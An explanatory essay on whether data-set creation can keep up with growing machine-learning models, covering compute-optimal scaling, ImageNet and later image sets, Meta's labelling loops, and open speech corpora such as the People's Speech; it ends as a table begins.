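# Can data-set creation keep pace with ever-larger machine-learning models?

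## The question, and why larger models need more data

In machine learning, a program called a model learns how to behave from examples, known together as a data set, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training repeatedly adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples. Over the past decade, builders have made models far larger and trained them on far more data. The largest language models now learn from tens of trillions of words, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. People have to write, collect, clean and often annotate this data, and faster computers do not by themselves make people faster at that work.

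A group from Harvard, Google, the company Landing AI and the non-profit consortium MLCommons asked whether existing practice was "sufficient to fuel future creation of open-source data sets" at the rate the field would need. In *Data Engineering for Everyone*, Janapa Reddi, Diamos and colleagues (2021) compared making a data set to programming before compilers and software libraries, because the work is slow, expensive, done by hand and hard to repeat. By an open data set they meant one that anyone can download. They noted that commercial users also need permission to reuse the contents, and that checking licences for millions of separate images or recordings remained an unsolved problem.

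### What the survey of papers counted

Janapa Reddi and colleagues examined nearly 2,000 papers from Facebook, Google and Microsoft, dated 2015 to 2020, to find out how much industrial research depended on open data sets. They searched each paper for "dataset" and related terms, then looked online for the data set it used. They counted a paper as using open data if its data set had a code repository or a download page, and 78.3% of the papers met that test.

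| Year | Facebook | Google | Microsoft | All three | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 68.2% | 85.2% | – | 77.6% | 49 |
| 2016 | 86.4% | 71.4% | – | 76.6% | 64 |
| 2017 | 77.3% | 77.0% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 293 |
| 2018 | 79.0% | 77.5% | 76.6% | 77.8% | 388 |
| 2019 | 72.0% | 77.7% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 536 |
| 2020 | 81.6% | 78.5% | 86.7% | 82.3% | 674 |

(The last two columns add up the companies' yearly counts. The published total omits Google's 27 papers from 2015, which would change it by less than a tenth of a point.)

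Janapa Reddi and colleagues read these figures as a rising trend, but the evidence for that is weak. The combined share stayed around 76% for five years and then rose in 2020, mostly because of Facebook and Microsoft. Only Microsoft's share climbed every year. Comparing the companies is also risky, because the survey picked Google's papers by conference and the other two's by subject.

The bigger limit is that 78.3% is a fair measure of the data researchers use in published papers, but shows almost nothing about the data companies use to train their products. Researchers who want others to check a result have good reason to report it on a set that those others can download, and Janapa Reddi and colleagues gave that reason for the popularity of open sets. A company that trains a speech recogniser for its own customers has no such motive, and may hold years of recordings that no outsider will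 ever see. The sorting also had no category for papers that used both an open set and a private one.

### Labelled examples and unlabelled text

The data sets at the front of the 2021 article were mostly labelled. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat or the transcript for a recording of speech. Examples include the famous ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images, and SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions. Sets like these serve a particular task, and somebody has to produce every answer, by hand or with the help of software. For this kind of data, keeping pace depends on the cost per example and how far better tools can reduce it. The same group was trying to reduce that cost for speech with the People's Speech, a collection of transcribed recordings.

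Language models turned this into a different problem. Developers build them in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that draws on nominees from more than 30 governments and international bodies. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word and averages about 0.8 of an English word. Nobody needs to label this text, because the right answer is the next token in it. In post-training, developers then refine the model using worked examples, people's judgements of its answers, and tasks that a computer can grade.

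Human effort limits the supply of labelled data. Pre-training uses text that people have already written, which is easy to copy but exists in a limited amount. Our World in Data (2026), explaining how Epoch AI counts, describes a data point as the smallest thing that triggers an update of the model. For a language model that is a single token, and for an image model it is a whole picture, so fourteen million images and fourteen trillion tokens cannot be compared directly.

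### From compute to tokens

For labelled sets nobody has a general formula for how much is enough. For pre-training text there is one, and it starts from simple bookkeeping. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes (the literature writes FLOP, for floating-point operations). For every token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about twice that work to calculate how each parameter should change. That makes six operations per parameter per token. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is

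C ≈ 6 × N × D

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They recorded the loss of each, meaning its average error in predicting the next token. One of their methods was to train models of many sizes with the same amount of compute and plot the loss against the size. As size increases, the loss falls and then rises. Models below the best size are too small to learn everything the text offers, and models above it are so large that the compute runs out before they have been trained on enough text.

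They also fitted a scaling law, a formula that links loss to size and data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

No model can get its loss below E, because human text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having finitely many parameters and finitely many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fitted values as α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. The best split is the N that minimises the loss when D is replaced with C/(6N). At that point, one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss as much as one per cent more tokens. Because α and β are close, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Across three methods of estimation, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size should grow as compute to the power 0.46 to 0.50, and data as compute to the power 0.50 to 0.54.

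This broke with earlier advice. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that a builder with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the tokens. The field had largely followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on a quarter or less of the text. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

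Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, became the rule of thumb. Put D = 20N into the compute formula and the model's size drops out:

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D, so D ≈ √(20C/6)

For a run of 10^26 operations, the formula gives a model of 0.9 trillion parameters and about 18 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion English words. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections are similar, with a compute-optimal model of one trillion parameters needing 1.27 × 10^26 operations and 21.2 trillion tokens. For 5 × 10^28 operations, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens.

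In the formula, the data needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold rise in compute requires ten times the data. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens. If compute keeps growing at the same pace, runs a hundred times larger would arrive after about three years and would need about 400 trillion tokens. Forecasts that models will use up public text by about 2028 rely on this kind of arithmetic.

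Data sets have grown somewhat faster than the formula implies. If compute grows fivefold a year, the number of tokens should grow about 2.2-fold. Bengio and colleagues report 2.5-fold yearly growth for training data, and Epoch AI estimates 3.7-fold for language data sets. These estimates cover different models and years, so the difference between them deserves little weight, but both exceed 2.2, for reasons explained later.

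### How well the twenty has held up

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than its fame suggests. For Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula pointed to a model of 40 billion parameters, which by the bookkeeping rule would be trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. Their method of picking the best run at each level of compute pointed to 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, about 22 per parameter. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore treat 20 as a calibration against real training runs, which seems right.

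Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the 2022 paper's measurements and disputed its fitted values and confidence intervals, though their replication still supported a ratio of about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous, by as much as 15.2% for some models. They repeated the fit under three readings of the counts and got roughly 20 each time. They also deliberately distorted the counts to see what would break the result. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets, while adding a constant made the ratio change as compute grew.

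Whether the ratio of data to model size drifts in practice is still an open question. *Neural Scaling Universality (2026)* derives from theory that size and data should each grow as the square root of compute, and finds this in the Chinchilla measurements and in Farseer, a newer collection of training runs. This would make the ratio a constant set by two measured coefficients. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta disagree in *Skaling* (2026). They point out that the 2022 formula adds the penalties for limited size and limited data as if they were independent, when in practice a larger model gains more from extra text. They raised the sum of the penalties to a power, which lets the two interact, and cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

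Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to the Farseer runs and extended them to 2 × 10^25 operations. The old formula gave about 380 tokens per parameter, and the new one gave 20 to 40. The best ratio fell as compute grew on Farseer but rose on Meta's own runs, which used a different mixture of text and code. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design, so a builder would have to measure it for each combination of the two.

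For a fixed amount of computation, data-set size grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters, so the disagreement over that ratio has a smaller effect on estimates of demand. At 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 to 40 tokens per parameter means a data set of 8 to 12 trillion tokens, and 380 means about 36 trillion. A difference of ten times or more in the ratio therefore changes the amount of text needed by three or four times.

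### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that a builder wants the lowest loss for a given training budget. Most builders also have other goals, as the record of real models shows. In the table below, the compute and token counts come mainly from Epoch AI, and the middle column applies the formula to each budget.

| Model | Training compute | Tokens by the rule | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
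| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.5 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.2 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 5.1 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11 trillion | 15.6 trillion |

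Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on close to 1,900 tokens per parameter, ten times as much text as the rule prescribes. This is overtraining, and Meta had a sound commercial reason for it. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it, and larger models cost more to run. If millions of people will use a model, it is worth using extra compute and text to make a small one perform well.

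DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both from Chinese laboratories, depart from the rule because they are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, so most of the parameters are unused at any moment. The N in the compute formula should therefore be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and it was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, or 400 per active parameter. The first ratio is close to Chinchilla's, but the model used more than four times as much text as the formula predicts for its compute.

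Both departures lead builders to use more text for a given amount of compute than the rule calls for. The last column of the table also suggests that compute no longer determines the amount. Five models whose compute budgets differ by a factor of fifty were all trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Seven models are a small sample, and some builders have used more (Epoch AI lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3). Still, once developers have assembled a good data set, they plausibly use all of it for every model in the family, whatever the model's size.

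Post-training has the opposite effect. Compute spent on it is not used to read new text, so applying the formula to a run's total compute overstates how much text the run needs. If half of a run of 10^26 operations went to post-training, the pre-training half would need about 13 trillion tokens instead of 18. Outsiders can seldom make this correction, because developers of the most advanced models publish little about how they build them. The correction is probably becoming more important. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, more than from making models larger.

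The formula's D counts the tokens a model reads, including repeats. Using D as the amount of text needed therefore also assumes that the model reads each token only once. This was true of the runs behind the 2022 rule, which never finished a full pass through the data set. A builder who repeats text needs less of it, with some loss of quality.

Human effort is still necessary despite these corrections. Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training as needing large amounts of data and compute, and post-training as highly labour-intensive, though model-written text is beginning to replace some of the labour. Developers who shift compute towards post-training need less new text but more worked examples and human judgements, which people have to produce one at a time, much as they once labelled photographs.

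## Labelled images: ImageNet and its successors

Before 2009, image-recognition researchers trained and compared their programs on small sets of photographs. PASCAL VOC, the best known, still had only 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. Fei-Fei Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton, wanted a set covering most of the nouns in English. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) aimed for 500 to 1,000 checked images each for most of WordNet's 80,000 noun groups, or about 50 million images in all.

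### Three attempts at labelling

The basic plan never changed: search engines would find candidate pictures for each category, and people would throw out the wrong ones. At first the people were to be Princeton undergraduates. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, showed how long that would take, assuming three people per picture and a very fast two pictures per second:

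40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 people ÷ 2 per second = 600 million seconds

This is 19 years of nonstop work for one person, or about 83 person-years of 2,000 working hours each. At the ten dollars an hour that Li had planned to pay, the work would have cost about $1.7 million. She concluded on her slide that "no graduate students would want to do this project".

The second idea was to let software help choose the images. Li and Deng (2017) explained in *Where have we been?* that they gave it up because a machine-selected set can only be as good as the best algorithms of its day, and they wanted one that would push algorithms further.

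The third attempt began in summer 2008, when the team found Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could pay strangers a few cents for a small task. The team first gathered candidate pictures from search engines, which returned at most about a thousand per query. To get more, Deng and colleagues used several engines, searched for every synonym, added the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into four other languages. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates for an average category, most of them wrong. Li found that an average of 26% of the candidates for mammals were correct, ranging from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

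Each worker then saw a group of candidate images with the category's definition and clicked on those that contained the object. Some workers skipped reading the definition, and WordNet's meanings can be surprising (one meaning of "keyboard" is a rack for hanging keys), so the team later added a quiz on it.

People also disagree more about some categories than others. For each category, the team had at least ten people vote on a first sample of images, then used the results to calculate how reliable a given set of votes was. Two yes votes and no no votes meant a 97% chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Adding one no vote lowered those figures to 85% and 68%. For the remaining pictures, workers kept voting until the confidence passed a fixed threshold, so the team paid for extra votes only where the category was hard.

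Li's team had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a final count of 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, less than a third of the 50 million images planned. Li and Deng put the workforce at 49,000 people from 167 countries.

### Did it cost under $40,000?

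Janapa Reddi and colleagues presented ImageNet as a model for today's data engineers because its makers labelled "about 10 million images" on a budget of less than $40,000. The image count matches Li's for April 2010. The budget is harder to confirm, since Li gave no total in her talks of 2010 or 2017. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on Li's memoir, describes a lab that spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances" and paid three people to look at each image.

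If a quarter of candidates were right, as with the mammals, finding 10 million good images would take roughly 115 million looks, at three per candidate. At two pictures a second, that is 16,000 hours of work, and $40,000 would pay $2.50 an hour. But the workers went through more than 160 million candidates in total, about eleven for every image kept. At that ratio, $40,000 for 10 million good images would pay about 85 cents an hour, with no pauses. So $40,000 is believable for the crowd work, at very low pay, but much too low for the whole project, which also took two years of work by professors and graduate students.

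The 2021 essay is less reliable on other details. Janapa Reddi and colleagues wrote that WordNet had 1.5 million words, but Li and Deng counted just over 150,000. Janapa Reddi and colleagues also wrote that semi-supervised learning algorithms, which learn from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples, steered the workers to the most promising images. According to the ImageNet team, software decided how many votes each picture needed, and the team rejected the idea of letting it choose the pictures. ImageNet was cheap mostly because the question was simple, the pool of workers was huge and the pay was low.

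That pool is no longer available because Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to the notice on the platform's website. Labelling work has largely moved to specialist firms.

### How clean the labels are

Deng and colleagues had independent checkers review 80 categories and reported that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors in 1,500 test images from the annual ImageNet competition, which gives the same figure. The team's conference poster, ImageNet (2009), gives a more cautious "over 97%".

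Later checks found much higher error rates. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model to flag suspicious labels, had people review them, and estimated that about 6% of the labels in the competition's validation set were wrong. Expert ecologists who examined that set's 13,450 pictures of wild animals found that 12% were mislabelled, and more than 90% in some classes.

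The two kinds of figure mostly measure different things. ImageNet's workers judged whether a picture contained whatever the search query had named. They never saw the alternatives, so a photograph of a guitarist on a stage passes as "acoustic guitar", although "stage" would do just as well. The wild animals show a separate problem. Several people without the relevant knowledge can all make the same mistake, so collecting more votes does not help.

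### Bigger sets, fewer checks

Demand for labelled images took off after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network, won the competition by about ten percentage points. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. By 2023 Google had trained ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters, on about 4 billion pictures. From AlexNet to ViT-22B, parameters grew about 370-fold and images about 3,000-fold. Labelling that many images by crowd voting would have cost more than Google was likely to pay, so Google and others found cheaper labels.

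| Data set | Images | Source of the labels | Check on the labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2009–2014) | 14.2 million | search terms | several people per image | free to researchers |
| JFT-300M (2017) | 300 million | signals from the web | software | Google only |
| JFT-3B (2021) | nearly 3 billion | partly automatic pipeline | little published | Google only |
| LAION-5B (2022) | 5.85 billion | captions on web pages | software | anyone, as links |

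JFT is a family of private Google data sets. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google labelled the version with 300 million images. Software generated more than a billion labels from signals such as web page text, links between pages and user behaviour, and a second program kept the 375 million that looked most reliable. These are weak labels, meaning that nobody checked them one by one, and about 20% were wrong.

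Training on JFT's 300 million images still improved models, despite the labelling errors. Sun and colleagues found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. Li and Deng quoted this result in 2017, but noted that most researchers still pre-trained on ImageNet's one-million-image subset. Nobody went back to hand-checking, because a gain that needs ten times the images is worth paying for only if the labels cost almost nothing. Google never released JFT, so outsiders could neither use it nor test its error rate.

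LAION, a German non-profit run largely by volunteers, built an open alternative from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It extracted every image that had a text description in the page's code. According to its 2022 paper on LAION-5B, it then scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches a picture, and dropped those that scored too low. This removed about nine in ten of the original 50 billion images. LAION published links and captions for the remaining 5.85 billion and left the images on their original websites.

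LAION-5B was 400 times larger than ImageNet and open to anyone, but people had looked at only a small fraction of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected were child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the set the same month. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups.

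The 2,236 links were such a tiny share of the data set that sampling would never have found them. The clean-up matched links against a list, so it caught only material that someone had already reported. It also could not affect copies that people had downloaded before the withdrawal, or models already trained on them.

Looking once at each of the 5.85 billion images, at two per second, would take about 400 person-years, or $8 million at ten dollars an hour. A large company could afford that, but not a volunteer group, which also could not lawfully view the illegal images.

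### Labelling loops

Neither JFT nor LAION-5B helps much with harder labels, such as those that show where an object is in a picture. A caption may mention a dog without marking its location. Robots, photo editors and medical software need that location, either as a box around each object or as a segmentation mask, an outline that follows the object's edge.

Drawing a box around an object is far slower than answering a multiple-choice question, so Russakovsky and colleagues split the job into three for ImageNet. One worker drew a single box, a second judged whether it was tight enough, and a third judged whether any object still lacked one. In an evaluation on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate and 97.9% of the images had all the boxes they needed. Still, by 2012 only about 40% of the competition's training images had boxes.

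When checking a box takes less work than drawing one, the obvious next step is to have a model draw it. *Best of both worlds*, by Russakovsky, Li and Fei-Fei, combines object detectors with crowd workers in a system that lets the user set a target precision or a limit on human effort. A labelling loop adds retraining. The model proposes labels, people correct them, and the model trains on the corrected labels to improve its next proposals.

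The best-documented loop is the three-stage one Meta used to build SA-1B, a set of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, *Segment Anything*, 2023).

| Stage | What people did | Seconds per mask | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | clicked on an object, then corrected the model's outline | 34, falling to 14 | 4.3 million |
| Semi-automatic | added the objects the model had missed | 34 | 5.9 million |
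| Automatic | nothing | none | 1.1 billion |

In the first stage Meta retrained the model six times, and the time per mask fell with each improvement. In the second, the model filled in the objects it detected with high confidence, and workers drew the rest. The time per mask went back up to 34 seconds because the easy objects were already done. In the last stage the model placed a grid of 32 by 32 points on each picture and proposed outlines for the objects at each point, without human help. The model generated 99.1% of the masks in the finished set automatically.

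Meta first filtered those masks automatically. It kept only the ones that the model estimated to be accurate, and discarded duplicates and masks that changed shape when the cut-off between object and background moved slightly. Professional annotators then corrected by hand all of the roughly 50,000 masks in 500 randomly chosen images. For 94% of these masks, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90%. Outlines of the same object drawn independently by two people typically overlap by 85% to 91%.

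That is a good result, with two caveats. The annotators edited the model's outline, which usually leaves the result closer to that outline than if they had drawn their own. The check also covered only the masks the model had drawn, so it did not measure how many objects the model missed.

Meta built SA-1B from photographs it had licensed from a supplier, which gave it a more secure legal basis than ImageNet or LAION-5B, since both relied on other people's pictures from the web. Meta released the data for research under its own licence, so companies could not use it to build products.

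### A billion outlines by hand

The saving in time is clearest in comparison with COCO, a Microsoft-led data set from 2014 for which crowd workers traced 2.5 million objects. Each thousand outlines took about 22 hours, or 79 seconds per outline. At that rate, a billion outlines would take 22 million hours, or 11,000 person-years.

For Meta's loop, the human work was at most:

- assisted stage: 4.3 million masks at 14 to 34 seconds, or 17,000 to 41,000 hours
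- semi-automatic stage: 5.9 million masks at 34 seconds, or 56,000 hours

Together that is 72,000 to 96,000 hours, or 36 to 48 person-years, between 200 and 300 times less than by hand. (It leaves out the engineers, the computers and the final quality check.)

Most of the saving came from letting the model work alone, which accounts for a factor of 40 or more, while the better tool accounts for a factor of six. If people had made the whole billion with the model's help, at the best speed of 14 seconds each, the job would still have taken about 1,900 person-years. The loop keeps pace with demand because people no longer look at most of the labels, so the quality of the labels depends on the tests that replace human checking.

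Li and Deng had rejected machine-made labels because such labels could be no better than the algorithms of the day. Meta's experience suggests that this was too strict, at least for outlines. In the first two stages, people kept supplying masks that the current model could not have produced, and Meta repeatedly retrained the model on them. The objection does apply to the third stage, in which people added no new knowledge. The model produced the billion masks by applying what it had learned from ten million to many more scenes.

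Meta then moved to video. In *SAM 2*, Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) timed three versions of the loop. Workers needed 37.8 seconds per frame when the older model handled each frame separately, 7.4 seconds when a new model carried the outline forward from frame to frame, and 4.5 seconds with the full SAM 2. Separate annotators checked the tracking of each object and sent back poor results. SAM 2 automatically generated about 70% of the roughly 643,000 tracked objects in the resulting data set.

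With SAM 3, which Meta published in November 2025, models took over part of the checking as well. SAM 3 has to find everything in a picture that fits a phrase, such as "striped cat", so checkers must judge whether the outlines are good and whether any are missing, as ImageNet's second and third workers did for boxes. Meta trained language models on people's answers until they judged almost as accurately as people did, which roughly doubled the speed of labelling. By Meta's measurements, the system was about five times faster than people alone when the object was absent from the picture, but only 36% faster when it was present. People still handled the cases where the models failed. The main set has 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases, and Meta added another 1.4 billion masks that no person had checked.

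### Rare things and expert labels

A loop can only start if the model's first proposals are worth correcting, and for rare or specialised objects they often are not. Such objects were already a problem for ImageNet at the search stage. About a fifth of the categories in the 2009 release had very few images, and some, such as one kind of bat, hardly appeared on the web at all.

Medical images are harder to collect and label because they are private and the labels need experts. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, judged it impossible to build a high-quality medical set on Mechanical Turk because of regulation and a lack of expertise. Larger general models have not removed the problem. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, tested leading models on 100 sets of specialised images. Without labelled examples, the models scored below 2% on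 the difficult medical sets. A radiologist correcting labels of that quality would have to redraw nearly all of them.

Once experts have supplied the first labels, a loop of model labelling and human correction does work. In *MedSAM2*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted Meta's video model to medical scans, had annotators correct its output and retrained it between rounds. They reported that this cut manual effort by more than 85%. The most demanding part of the study covered 5,000 tumours and other lesions on CT scans, while SA-1B contains about 220,000 times as many masks.

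## Transcribed speech: the People's Speech data set

Training a speech recogniser requires recordings and their transcripts, and transcribing is the expensive part. Janapa Reddi and colleagues used the People's Speech to test whether better tools could reduce that cost. In 2021 they reported collecting and labelling about 87,000 hours of speech for less than $20,000, compared with a projected $10 million for labelling by hand.

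They also described it as 100 times bigger than any other public set. That is roughly true only against LibriSpeech, a popular collection of 1,000 hours of audiobooks. Another audiobook collection, MLS, already had 32,000 hours in English alone. The $10 million is also on the high side, at $115 per hour of audio. *The People's Speech* (Galvez, Diamos and colleagues, 2021), the same group's paper on the finished data set, gives the price of hand labelling as $50 an hour. Even at that price, labelling 87,000 hours by hand would cost more than 200 times as much as the $20,000.

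### From 87,000 hours to 31,000

The set that MLCommons published later in 2021 had about 31,000 hours, and its contents differed from those of the announced version. On its *People's Speech* page, MLCommons promised 59 languages. According to *Prosperity of the Commons*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the 87,000 hours included audio from the internet, audiobooks and about 5,000 hours of synthetic speech, for which the builders had the language model GPT-3 write text and a speech synthesiser read it aloud. Synthetic speech needs no transcriber, because the text exists before the recording, and the builder can include as many rare words as necessary. But it contains only the synthesiser's voices, which seldom hesitate or talk over each other.

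The published set came entirely from the Internet Archive, a digital library, where Galvez and colleagues found 52,500 hours of audio with transcripts and suitable licences. This left out the 5,000 synthetic hours. Nearly all the audio was English, and the next largest language, Malay, had 40 hours. Galvez and colleagues did not explain the drop from 87,000 to 52,500 hours, but the change of sources probably accounts for much of it. Quality checks then removed about 21,000 more hours.

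Licensing limited the choice of sources. Galvez and colleagues described how Baidu, the Chinese internet company, tried in 2018 to release 12,000 hours of speech from 9,600 paid speakers. Its lawyers found that the speakers had agreed only to Baidu using their recordings, and nobody could track down thousands of people to ask again. The People's Speech therefore used only audio whose licence was already clear. More than half of the 52,500 hours were works of the US government, which are free of copyright, which helps explain why the set is so American. The group avoided YouTube because its terms of service forbid downloading, even for openly licensed videos.

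### Forced alignment

The labelling was cheap because people had already written the transcripts, mostly as subtitles, but these were not ready for training. Recognisers learned from clips of about 15 seconds, while the typical recording lasted half an hour and the longest more than 13 hours. The subtitles' time stamps were too imprecise for cutting the recordings into clips, and some subtitles were translations, speaking notes or descriptions of the picture.

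Forced alignment, a standard technique for matching a known text to a recording, dealt with most of this:

1. An existing speech recogniser transcribes the whole recording and notes when each word occurs. This draft contains mistakes, but its timings are good.
2. Software cuts the draft into pieces of about 15 seconds.
3. For each piece, a program called DSAlign searches the human transcript for the passage that resembles it most. The clip gets the human wording as its label, and the draft supplies only the start and end times.
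4. The software compares the two texts letter by letter and drops the clip if they differ too much.

Galvez and colleagues discarded clips with a character error rate, the share of letters that differ, above 50%. They also discarded any recording that took DSAlign more than 200 seconds to process, which removed a tenth of the data. For the release they lowered the limit to 38%, as they explained in The Gradient's *New Datasets to Democratize Speech Recognition Technology*, and split the remaining audio into 19,427 "clean" hours and 11,413 "noisy" ones. The discarded material included an audiobook read by a speech synthesiser.

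The alignment took three days on rented computers and cost about $3,000, or 10 cents for each hour of speech in the final set. The cost excludes the engineers' time and the work of typing the original subtitles. So the People's Speech shows that existing transcripts are cheap to reuse, a weaker result than the cheap labelling promised in the 2021 essay.

### How good the labels are

Galvez and colleagues had a professional transcriber check the labels of 100 random clips. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Of the 100 labels, 34 were perfect, 22 had error rates of up to 8% (about what people achieve on spontaneous speech), and 44 had higher rates, up to 35%. Many of the bad labels had missing or extra words at the start or end because the software had cut the audio in the wrong place.

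A model trained on 20,000 hours of the data set had a word error rate of 9.98% on LibriSpeech's easier test. The rate on that test is 5.83% for human transcribers and was 1.9% for a similar model trained on LibriSpeech. The People's Speech model had a rate of 26.91% on LibriSpeech's harder test. An earlier abstract of *The People's Speech* reported 32.17% on the easier test, so the training method and the filtering probably matter as much as the recordings.

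Audiobooks are an unfair test for a model trained on hearings and interviews, but the group had no free test set of noisy conversation and did not make one. People's Speech has not become a standard data set. *Loquacious Set* (Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) lists it among large collections with problems such as unreliable transcripts, unsuitable licences or missing test sets, and offers 25,000 hours of commercially usable English instead.

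### Whisper and the demand for speech

In 2022 OpenAI trained a recogniser called Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, 22 times the size of the People's Speech. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team collected recordings from the internet that already had transcripts. About 438,000 hours were English, 117,000 were in 96 other languages, and 125,000 paired foreign speech with an English translation. Transcribing it all by hand at $50 per hour of audio would have cost $34 million.

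The labels were weak, and the team checked them mostly with software, removing transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those without a comma, and pairs whose speech and text were in different languages. After training a first model, the team inspected by hand the sources on which the model made the most mistakes and deleted the bad ones. OpenAI released the models but did not release the data.

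Radford and colleagues also trained a mid-sized model on random samples of the data, to see how much the quantity mattered.

| Hours in the sample | Word errors, English | Word errors, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

For English, a model trained on a sample slightly smaller than the People's Speech had an error rate within 2.4 points of one trained on a set 25 times larger. Other languages gained much more from extra data, since each had only a small share of it. Across languages, Radford and colleagues found that the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's hours of training audio, which implies that a tenfold increase cuts it by about 44%.

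Demand has grown since then. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the latest large Whisper model was trained on about 5 million hours of weakly labelled audio. Google trained its Universal Speech Model on 12 million hours of untranscribed YouTube audio, then on 90,000 labelled hours. This works because a model can learn a good deal about speech by filling in hidden stretches of sound, so only the much smaller second stage needs transcripts.

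### Open speech in 2025 and 2026

MLCommons' *Introducing the Unsupervised People's Speech dataset* describes a successor to the People's Speech with more than a million hours of Internet Archive audio and no transcripts. Software identified 821,412 of those hours as speech. The largest open set is now YODAS v3, published in September 2026. Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) searched YouTube in 147 languages for videos with an open licence. The People's Speech team had avoided YouTube on legal advice.

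| Open data set | Hours | Languages | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
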